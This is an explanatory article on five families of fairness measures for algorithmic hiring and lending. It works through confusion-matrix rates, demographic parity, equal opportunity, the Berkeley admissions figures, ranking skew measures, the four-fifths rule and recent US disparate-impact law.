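# Five families of fairness measures: outcome, accuracy, process, representational and impact

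## What a fairness measure is and how measures are sorted into five families

A fairness measure is a number that describes how differently an automated decision system treats groups of people. Employers, banks and courts use such systems to rank job applicants, approve loans and help judges decide whom to detain before trial. The number might be the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom a hiring system puts forward for interview. A gap of zero means the system treats the two groups alike in that one respect. Its predictions may still be wrong more often for women, or it may steer them toward worse-paid jobs, so researchers have proposed dozens of measures.

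Fairness measurement is older than machine learning. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, that psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s by looking at how well the tests predict performance at school or work. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues sorted the measures that hiring researchers use into five families. The families differ in what an auditor compares: who gets the job, for whom the predictions are wrong, what the decision is based on, how a text or model portrays each group, and what happens to people afterwards.

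### How a prediction becomes a decision

A hiring system uses recorded information about an applicant, called features, such as years of experience, degrees and the words in a CV. The file may also hold sensitive attributes, such as sex, ethnicity or age, by which an auditor will later compare groups. The employer wants to know something nobody can observe yet, such as whether the applicant would do the job well. Developers call the recorded version of that unknown the target, or label, and train the system on past cases in which somebody has already filled it in.

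The target is a recorded outcome, which may differ from the outcome the decision-maker cares about. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of pretrial detention, where the court cares about whether a released person will commit a crime, but the data show only whether the police arrested that person again. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the target will make that group look more criminal than it is. In hiring, the target may be a manager's rating or whether a recruiter called an applicant back. In this literature, calling an applicant "qualified" usually means only that the target is positive.

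The system computes a score from the features, typically an estimate of the probability that the target is positive. A score need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Predicting diabetes for people whose index is above 30 turns it into a classifier, though not a very accurate one.

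That cut-off at 30 is a threshold, and applying it is the last step. A person with features v gets a score ψ(v), and the decision is 1 if ψ(v) ≥ c and 0 otherwise. A bank that sets c at 0.7 lends to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is 70% or more. If it raises c, it makes fewer bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid. When the two mistakes cost the same and the score is accurate, the best threshold is one half. When a wrongly granted loan costs more than a wrongly refused one, the best threshold is higher.

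The decision maker chooses the threshold, and the same scores can lead to quite different decisions and gaps between groups depending on that choice. Recruiters often read only the top of a ranked list, in which case the rank where they stop reading serves as the threshold.

### Why auditors compare groups

An applicant cannot tell from one rejection letter whether sex or ethnicity affected the decision, but an auditor with thousands of records can at least see whether rejections fall more heavily on one group. *Classification* explains that discrimination concerns socially salient categories that have been a basis for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment in the past. United States law protects categories including race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth.

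An audit's findings can depend on which groups the auditor compares. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The records covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for mid-salary jobs, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times that of the group with the highest rate, and the corresponding ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the rate of men, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 285 records.

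An auditor who had stopped at the overall comparison would have reported parity. The same problem has come up in court. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women, who could not establish sex discrimination because white women did not suffer it, or race discrimination because Black men did not. Comparing groups also requires a record of who belongs to each one, and in the Barcelona data 24% of the records had no entry for gender.

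### The confusion matrix and its rates

An auditor who has both the decision and the target for each person can sort applicants into four groups. True positives are qualified applicants whom the system selects, and false negatives are qualified applicants whom it rejects. False positives are unqualified applicants whom it selects, and true negatives are unqualified applicants whom it rejects. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of people in each group.

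A "positive" result can be good or bad for the person it concerns. In hiring, a positive decision is good for the applicant. But analysts who predict loan default commonly make default the positive class, so a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the system has marked as risky. *Classification* identifies this as a frequent source of confusion. Mitchell and colleagues avoid it in their lending example by assigning the value 1 to both repaying and granting the loan, so a decision is "correct" when the two values match.

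Suppose a company runs 200 applications through a system, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Half of the applicants in group A and a fifth of those in group B are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
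| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |

The example assumes that the auditor knows the target for all 200 people. In practice, employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done, and a bank cannot observe whether someone would have repaid a loan it never made. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

Counts are awkward to compare when one group has 50 qualified members and the other has 20, so auditors turn them into rates. They need to take some care in choosing the denominator, which is the set of people among whom they are counting.

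The system selects 40 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false negative rate is 20%. It also selects 10 of the group's 50 unqualified applicants, which gives a false positive rate of 20%.

One can also start from the decision. The system selects 50 people from group A, and 40 of them are qualified, so its precision for that group is 80%. It selects 32 people from group B, and 16 of them are qualified, so its precision there is 50%. The false discovery rate is one minus precision. The negative predictive value is the share of rejected people who are unqualified.

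Three more rates have the whole group as the denominator: the base rate (the share who are qualified), the selection rate (the share the system selects) and accuracy (the share for whom the decision matches the target).

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified / all | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | selected / all | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | true positives / qualified | 80% | 80% |
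| False negative rate | false negatives / qualified | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | false positives / unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| True negative rate | true negatives / unqualified | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | true positives / selected | 80% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | false positives / selected | 20% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value | true negatives / rejected | 80% | 94% |
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) / all | 80% | 80% |

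Several of these rates come in pairs that add up to one, such as the true positive rate and the false negative rate. If two groups have the same value for one rate in a pair, they also have the same value for the other.

Mitchell and colleagues link the choice of denominator to the point of view of the person using the rate. Rates that begin with the target suit the people the system judges, because a qualified applicant would like to know how often it selects qualified applicants. The employer, when deciding, knows only whom the system has picked and wants to know how many of those picks will turn out well, so rates that begin with the decision are a better fit.

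The auditor turns a rate into a fairness measure by comparing it across groups, usually by subtraction or division. For the same 200 decisions, subtracting the selection rates above gives 18 percentage points, and subtracting the true positive rates gives zero.

### Where the five families come from

Fabris and colleagues derived the five families from a systematic review. They searched three scholarly databases for articles whose titles combined a word for algorithms, a word for hiring and a word for fairness, and read the top 100 results. They kept only the articles that audited a system quantitatively or proposed a new method, then followed citations backward and forward from those to find more. They grouped the measures by the property of a system each one targets, which they call its "flavor".

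Outcome fairness measures compare how often candidates from each group get the result they want, such as a place on the shortlist.

Accuracy fairness is closer to the decision maker's view. It aims for predictions that are equally accurate for every group, and errors count the same whether they help or hurt the candidate.

Process fairness concerns the grounds for a decision. Some researchers have measured it by asking people whether they approve of using a given feature in the decision. In hiring, it has mostly been measured by how well one can guess a person's sensitive attributes from the rest of their file.

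Representational fairness concerns stereotypes, for instance in the wording of a job advertisement, which can change who applies in the first place.

Impact fairness links the decision to later benefit or harm. An example is the difference in average wage between the jobs that a system matches with men and those it matches with women.

An auditor can compute many of the outcome measures and some of the accuracy measures from the confusion matrix alone. The other three families mostly require information that the matrix leaves out, such as the applicants' features, the text of the advertisement or the pay for the job. This may partly explain why the 21 measures in the survey's summary table are so unevenly spread. Thirteen belong to outcome fairness, three to accuracy fairness, three to process fairness, and one each to representational and impact fairness. Fabris and colleagues attribute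 the rarity of impact measures to the broader understanding they require of the social setting around the algorithm.

The count shows how many formulas each family has, not how often people use them. Six articles in the review used the same process measure, sensitive AUC, and no other measure in the table appeared in more. The count also covers only hiring, so a family with one measure here may be much larger in other fields. Five of the thirteen outcome measures depend on the target, so an auditor can't always ignore it when using outcome measures. One of the five is the difference in true positive rates, which is an outcome measure because qualified candidates hope to be selected.

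The borders between the five families are open to argument, and other authors divide the field differently. *Classification*, for example, reduces the dozens of criteria to three. The five families have had some use since the survey appeared. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which studies complaints that job seekers post on Reddit, describes earlier hiring research in terms of outcome, accuracy, representation and process. But two of its five authors also worked on the survey, so this is not independent support.

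### Group fairness and individual fairness

As Fabris and colleagues present them, all five families measure group fairness, which means the auditor computes a value for each group and compares the results. Their review found only one article on the main alternative, individual fairness, which requires that similar people be treated similarly regardless of group.

In the example, the system rejects 10 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A. Every rate in the table stays the same whichever 10 they are, but the choice matters a good deal to the applicants. If one of the 10 has practically the same record as someone the system selected, she has a complaint that no group rate reflects.

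Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this into a precise condition. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 for people who are alike in everything relevant to the task up to 1 for people who are entirely unlike. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible decision. The system is fair to individuals if, for every pair of people,

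D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With only two possible decisions, D can be the plain difference in the chance of selection. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may then differ in their chances by at most ten percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues say that justifying access to the similarity metric d is among the most challenging parts of their approach, and they imagine that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organization might propose one. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) likewise explains that individual fairness is harder to put into practice because people disagree about what makes two individuals similar, whereas group rates only require counting.

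*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) treats the two ideas as complementary, with a separate measure for each. A system can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Suppose only qualification counts, so that two qualified applicants are at distance 0 and a qualified and an unqualified applicant are at distance 1. A system that gives every qualified applicant an 80% chance of selection and every unqualified applicant a 20% chance, regardless of group, meets the condition of Dwork and colleagues. On average it also produces the table above, in which the selection rate is 50% for group A and 32% for group B. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees equal selection rates only when the two groups, taken as wholes, are close together under the metric.

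## Outcome fairness: who gets selected

Outcome fairness measures take the applicant's side, and the simplest of them need only two facts about each person, the group and the decision.

### Equal selection rates

A system satisfies demographic parity when it selects the same share of every group. Auditors report a departure from parity as a difference or as a ratio. The difference is

P(selected | A) − P(selected | B),

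where P(selected | A) is the share of group A that the system selects. For the 200 applications in the example, that is 50% − 32%, or 18 percentage points. The ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. Here it is 32/50 = 0.64, so a member of group B had 64% of the chance that a member of group A had. United States agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign, and the example is well below that line.

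With more than two groups, auditors usually compare the lowest rate with the highest. Fabris and colleagues consider the result easy to interpret as long as the auditor also names the two groups. Computer scientists often call the ratio "disparate impact", after the legal doctrine it comes from, although a court needs more than a low ratio to hold an employer liable.

The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions when a system selects very few people. Suppose an employer selects 2% of applicants from group A and 0.1% from group B. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, which looks negligible. The ratio is 0.05, so applicants from group A were twenty times as likely to be selected. The same difference between rates of 50% and 48.1% would give a ratio of 0.96.

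The ratio can also mislead. If each group has 1,000 applicants and the employer hires 20 from group A and one from group B, one more hire from group B would double the ratio. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. The same employer rejects 98% of group A and 99.9% of group B, which gives a ratio of 0.98. The safest course is to publish the rates themselves, along with the number of applicants.

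Still, selection rates are practical. The auditor does not need to know who was qualified, so selective labels are not a problem and a manager's unfair ratings cannot distort the result. This is an advantage in hiring, since Fabris and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Selection rates are also available on the day the employer decides, while job performance takes months or years to show, and anyone who understands percentages can follow them.

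### Equal rates among the qualified

The employer in the example has an obvious reply. Half of group A was qualified and only a fifth of group B, so naturally it picked more people from group A. An auditor can test that reply with equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B).

Both rates are 80% in the example, so the system passes, even though the same decisions fail demographic parity. (One could also class this as an accuracy measure, because it counts correct selections.)

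This measure has several variants. Some auditors divide the false negative rates instead of subtracting the true positive rates, which emphasizes differences between groups when mistakes are rare. If a system selects 99% of the qualified applicants in one group and 96% in another, the difference is three points, but a qualified member of the second group is four times as likely to be rejected. Fabris and colleagues also describe a version that does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the largest gap between the two groups' true positive rates at any possible threshold, calculated from the scores of the qualified applicants.

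Measuring equal opportunity requires the target, so any flaw in the target is also a flaw in the measure. Suppose 40 members of group B would do the job well, but managers rate only 20 of them as good performers. The system still passes the test, because the other 20 count as unqualified.

Qualification is only one of the factors that might excuse a gap. Fabris and colleagues call a measure conditional if it accepts group differences that come from factors the auditor regards as legitimate grounds. An auditor might compare selection rates only among applicants with the same degree and the same experience. With many factors there are soon too few people in each cell to compare, and auditors turn to regression. A common form is

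log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·s + γ·x,

where p is an applicant's probability of selection, s is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and x stands for the accepted factors. The coefficient β measures the part of the gap that the accepted factors do not explain.

In the example, the odds of selection are 50 to 50 in group A and 32 to 68 in group B. With no accepted factors in the equation, β is the logarithm of 0.47, or about −0.75. If the auditor adds qualification as an accepted factor, β becomes zero, because the system selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups. In this regression, qualification accounts for the whole 18-point gap.

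No statistical test can settle which factors belong in x. Fabris and colleagues connect the choice to a person's worldview, in particular how far they believe group differences in the data reflect measurement error and unjust social structures. For example, gaps in employment history hurt an applicant's chances, and women have more of them because they do more of the caregiving. An auditor who accepts an unbroken work record as a legitimate factor will find less bias against women than one who doesn't. An employer who can add enough such factors can make almost any measured difference in selection rates disappear.

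### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known case of conditioning comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 its graduate programmes admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). Each department made its own admissions decisions, so they looked at departments separately. These are the figures for the six largest, which statistics courses have used ever since:

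| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Taken together, the six departments fail demographic parity badly, with a ratio of women's admission rate to men's of 0.68. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because about half of the men applied to departments A and B, which were easy to get into, while only 7% of the women did. If every department had admitted women at its rate for men, 555 women would have got in, compared with the 557 who did.

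Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Across the university, Bickel and his colleagues found about as many departments leaning toward women as toward men. When they pooled the figures in a way that accounted for each department making its own decisions, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

The reversal holds only if the choice of department is a legitimate reason for a gap. It seems to be legitimate when judging an admissions committee, which has no control over who applies to other departments. It is less clear when judging the university, which has some say in how many places each department can offer. Bickel and his co-authors still saw a problem in the overall gap. They traced it to earlier schooling and socialization, which steered women toward fields that were more crowded and less well funded. The department figures also don't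 rule out bias by the committees. If the women who applied to department D were on average stronger candidates than the men, nearly equal admission rates would conceal a bias against them.

### Rankings and audiences

For software that ranks applicants, Fabris and colleagues describe a measure called skew at k:

skew@k = log(share of the group in the top k places / desired share).

Suppose the system ranks its top ten as A A A B A A B A A B. Group B has three of the ten places. If the desired share is one half, because half of all applicants belong to group B, then group B's skew at 10 is log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51, using natural logarithms. Group A's is log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. A negative value means that the group has fewer places than it should. The result depends on how many ranks are counted. At rank 5 the skew for group B is −0.92, and at rank 3 it is undefined because group B has no places.

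The skew depends even more on the desired share. Only 20 of the 70 qualified applicants (29%) belong to group B. If the auditor uses that as the desired share, the skew at 10 becomes slightly positive (0.05), which means the same list now favours group B. Fabris and colleagues see it as a merit that the measure requires the auditor to name a target openly, though that target may still be the wrong one.

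The normalized discounted cumulative KL divergence (NDKL) covers every rank at once. At each rank, the auditor uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between distributions, to measure how far the groups' shares up to that rank are from the desired shares. This divergence is the sum of each group's skew multiplied by its actual share. The auditor then takes a weighted average of the divergences, giving rank k a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1) so that the top of the list counts most. An NDKL of zero would mean that the shares match perfectly at every rank.

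For the list above, with a desired share of one half, NDKL is about 0.4, but this number is hard to interpret. Swapping the As and Bs gives the same value, so NDKL does not show which group is ahead. Even a list that alternates strictly between the groups scores about 0.16, because one group has to come first. Fabris and colleagues add that a group's surplus at one rank does not cancel its shortage at another, and can worsen the score even when it compensates the group.

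A simpler alternative is to add up the weights of the places each group holds. Group B has 30% of the places in the list but only 23% of the total weight, because its members are ranked lower. This roughly estimates each group's share of a recruiter's attention, if attention falls off at the same rate as the weights.

Sometimes the auditor cannot see the applicant pool. A company that pays for a job advertisement on a social network learns how many men and women saw it, but not how many were online and could have seen it. Without that denominator, auditors of advertising cannot compute a selection rate, so they use representation among those selected, P(group | selected). In the example, 32 of the 82 people selected, or 39%, belong to group B.

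That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if 39% of the people online belonged to group B, the platform treated both groups alike. One solution is to run two advertisements at the same time with the same targeting, so that both draw on the same pool, and compare their audiences. Fabris and colleagues cite several studies in which delivery followed gender and race stereotypes about jobs even though the advertisers designed neutral campaigns. The platforms were trying to get the most views or clicks for the money.

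### Whether a gap needs justifying

All these measures assume that a gap between groups is a concern. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discusses why it might be. If one employer turned away left-handed applicants, we might think the policy silly, but left-handed people could work elsewhere. Race and sex, however, have limited people's access to jobs, schooling, credit and housing all at once, and children also inherit the disadvantage tied to race. One more employer with a low selection rate adds to the disadvantage these groups already face.

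The chapter gives six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. It may rest on irrelevant traits or needlessly coarse generalizations, express prejudice or disrespect, penalize people for what they cannot control, or compound an earlier injustice. Most of these are objections to using race or sex in a decision, and a system may produce a gap without using either. The chapter gives two reasons for looking at gaps anyway. An employer may be discriminating on purpose through a proxy, such as first names, and the gap may reveal this. Or the employer may be using a criterion that is irrelevant to the job but happens to exclude one group, which in practice is much like excluding the group directly.

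The difficult case is a criterion that does predict job performance. Here the base-rate objection comes in: if the groups differ in how many of their members are qualified, a fair process will select them at different rates. In the example, a perfect system would select all 70 qualified applicants and nobody else. Its selection rates would be 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.4, which is worse than the 0.64 of the actual, error-prone system. To reach parity with the same 82 selections, the employer would have to take 41 people from each group. It would then be turning away at least nine qualified applicants from group A and accepting at least 21 unqualified ones from group B. (Parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ.)

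*Relative notions of fairness* connects this objection with a narrow view of equality of opportunity, which requires only that an employer treat similar people similarly. On this view, if an employer needs people with certain training and one group has less of it, the employer is not to blame. But the employer also gets to decide what counts as similar. A company could rank applicants by how low a salary they would accept and treat everyone with the same minimum salary alike, which few people would call rewarding merit.

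The base rates themselves may also be biased, because they are calculated from recorded targets and the records may be biased. Even when they are accurate, the difference between groups may come from worse schools or earlier discrimination. On a middle view, employers should partly discount such differences, even if this makes their predictions less accurate. On a broad view, which the chapter associates with the philosopher John Rawls, fairness depends on whether society as a whole lets people of similar ability and ambition achieve similar success. The gap may then be unjust without being the employer's fault.

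The base-rate objection seems to defeat the view that every employer must always select groups at equal rates. It is much weaker against treating a gap in selection rates as a reason to ask for an explanation, because someone can check whether qualified candidates were unevenly distributed across groups. American employment law has largely treated gaps this way.

### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

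Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, recounts how selection rates entered the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the statute also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

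Under amendments Congress passed in 1991, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

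The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step and comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and agencies also consider statistical significance and small numbers. If an employer had ten applicants from each of two groups and selected five from one and three from the other, the ratio would be 0.6, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.8. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap at least as large as 50 to 32 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Even if there is adverse impact, the employer can keep using a test that it has shown to be job-related.

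New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, is a disclosure law based on the same ratio. According to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, AI tools for employment decisions must undergo bias audits, and employers must make public disclosures and notify candidates and employees. Under the city's rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. There is no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.64 and still comply.

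In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), found problems in how the city handled complaints and inaccuracies in its compliance reviews.

The federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust their hiring numbers by race, and that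 the government may not pressure employers to do what it could not do itself.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main illustration is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then threw out the results for fear of being sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by doing so. The Office reads the case as evidence that employers are under pressure to balance their numbers, because the city gave in even though it had no strong reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact case. It acknowledges the ruling, which could instead be taken as proof that the law already stops employers from such balancing.

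The opinion reduces selection rates to evidence that an employer may be discriminating on purpose. It also makes the second step much easier for employers, who would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged mainly by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. The two sides disagree mostly about how employers respond to a bad ratio. The rule works as *Griggs* intended if they look for a better test, but the Office of Legal Counsel has a point if they quietly hire by quota. Its opinion relies more on court cases and legal reasoning about incentives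 than on data about how often employers do either.

Other agencies have followed. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this change to have limited effect on private employers. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

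The EEOC also voted 2–1 on 21 July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity. The agency has required these reports since 1966, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). They cover employees, not applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate selection rates. The Uniform Guidelines separately require the applicant records needed for that calculation, and in June the White House extended the approval for collecting them to June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

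The legal position in late 2026 is unsettled. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but it appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Title VII itself has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law.

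Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer in New York can now be liable for an AI system's discriminatory impact unless the employer shows that the tool is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory practice would work. A private employer with a ratio of 0.64 therefore faces less risk from the federal government than it did two years ago, but it can still lose in court.

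### What equal rates can hide

Selection rates can be equal even when an employer chooses carelessly from one group. Suppose the employer in the example keeps its 50 selections from group A, 40 of whom are qualified, and fills another 50 places from group B by drawing lots. On average, only 10 of the people selected from group B are qualified, yet demographic parity holds. A year later, 80% of the recruits from group A are doing well, compared with 20% of those from group B, and the employer has figures that seem to justify hiring fewer people from group B.

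Dwork and colleagues described this danger as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which someone deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against it. Unqualified people can also be selected through carelessness, if recruiters know how to read one group's applications but not the other's. The unqualified recruits may be worse off for having been selected. An auditor who looks only at selection rates would miss the problem, but one with access to the target would see that the true positive rates are 80% and 50%.

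Dwork and colleagues also pointed out that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser could show a job advertisement to equal shares of two groups but, in one group, choose the people least likely to be interested.

A second weakness comes from auditing one decision at a time. Fabris and colleagues divide hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and the later evaluation of employees, and software may be used in each. Suppose group B's selection rate is 0.85 times group A's at screening and again at interview. Each stage passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio over both stages is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which fails. Comparing applicants also can't reveal that the job advertisement never reached most of group B.

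Final selection rates can also hide a disparity at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. The pass rate was 54% for Black candidates and 80% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates was no defence, because it did not help those who had lost their chance of promotion by failing the test.

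Selection rates also depend on the choice of comparison pool. An employer whose advertisement deters all but the most determined women may select women at a higher rate than men because few other women applied. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because cannery workers were not necessarily candidates for the other jobs. It said the right pool was generally the qualified people in the relevant labor market.

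On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider a similar question about four selective middle schools in Maryland, in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) describes the dispute. After the district began considering the poverty levels of applicants' schools, the share of admitted students who were Asian American fell. A group of parents sued, claiming that the district had intended this. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students' share of those admitted was still at least as large as their share of applicants.

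Asian American students were doing well compared with the applicant pool but had lost ground compared with earlier years. The parents argue that if only the applicant pool counts, a government could set racial targets and meet them without ever having to answer for its intentions. The district replies that its policy is a colorblind lottery. The case is about proving intentional discrimination, which differs from disparate impact under Title VII, but according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the ruling could also affect employment law.

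## Accuracy fairness: whose predictions are wrong

Accuracy fairness measures compare how often, or by how much, a system's predictions are wrong in each group. They can reveal that an employer knows much less about one group than another, even when it selects both at the same rate.

### Comparing errors across groups

The simplest measure is the gap in accuracy between groups. In the example with 200 applications, accuracy is 80% in both groups, so the gap is zero and the system passes, although its selection rates differ by 18 percentage points.

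Plain accuracy is easy to satisfy when few members of a group are qualified. Suppose the employer stopped reading group B's applications and rejected all 100. It would be right about the 80 unqualified applicants and wrong about the 20 qualified ones, so accuracy for group B would still be 80% and the accuracy gap would still be zero.

The survey by Fabris and colleagues doesn't list the plain accuracy gap among its measures. It lists the gap in the balanced classification rate, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

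BCR = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

In the example, this is (80% + 80%) / 2 = 80% for each group, so the system passes again. But if the employer rejected everyone in group B, that group's true positive rate would be 0% and its true negative rate 100%. Its balanced rate would fall to 50%, the same as a coin toss, and the gap between the groups would be 30 points.

Another measure uses mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It is the amount, in bits, by which learning the system's decision reduces one's uncertainty about whether an applicant is qualified. If y is the target and ŷ the decision,

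MI = Σ p(y, ŷ) · log₂[ p(y, ŷ) / (p(y) · p(ŷ)) ],

where the sum runs over the four cells of the confusion matrix. A decision that has nothing to do with the target gives zero bits. For group A in the example the result is 0.28 bits, and for group B it is 0.18 bits.

The system that passed the other two tests fails this one because the groups have different base rates. Half of group A is qualified, so an applicant's chances of being qualified are even before we see the decision. Four-fifths of group B is unqualified, so the decision has less uncertainty to remove, even though the system makes errors at the same rates in both groups. An auditor who finds a gap in mutual information should check whether the base rates alone could have produced it.

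Some systems predict a quantity, such as a performance rating from 0 to 100, and the auditor then needs to know how far off each prediction is. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the prediction and the target, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low. The fairness measure is the difference between the two groups' averages:

mean of |y − score| in group A − mean of |y − score| in group B.

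### Errors without a direction

Suppose a hiring system scores every applicant in group A 5 points too high and every applicant in group B 5 points too low. The mean absolute error is 5 in both groups, so the gap between them is zero. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, an applicant from group A who deserves 66 scores 71 and gets an interview, while an applicant from group B who deserves 74 scores 69 and does not.

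An auditor can detect this by keeping the sign of the errors. Subtracting the score from the target gives an average error of −5 in group A and +5 in group B, a difference of 10 points. Fabris and colleagues call this the mean error difference and class it as an outcome measure. That makes sense because a score that is too high usually helps a candidate and one that is too low usually hurts them.

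The signed measure can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the system scores everyone in group A exactly right, but scores half of group B 10 points too high and the other half 10 points too low. The signed gap is zero, but the absolute gap is 10. If applicants need a score of 70 to get an interview, a member of group B who deserves 75 has an even chance of missing out, while an equally good member of group A is sure to get one. Auditors who have the targets can compute both gaps, so there is little reason to publish only one.

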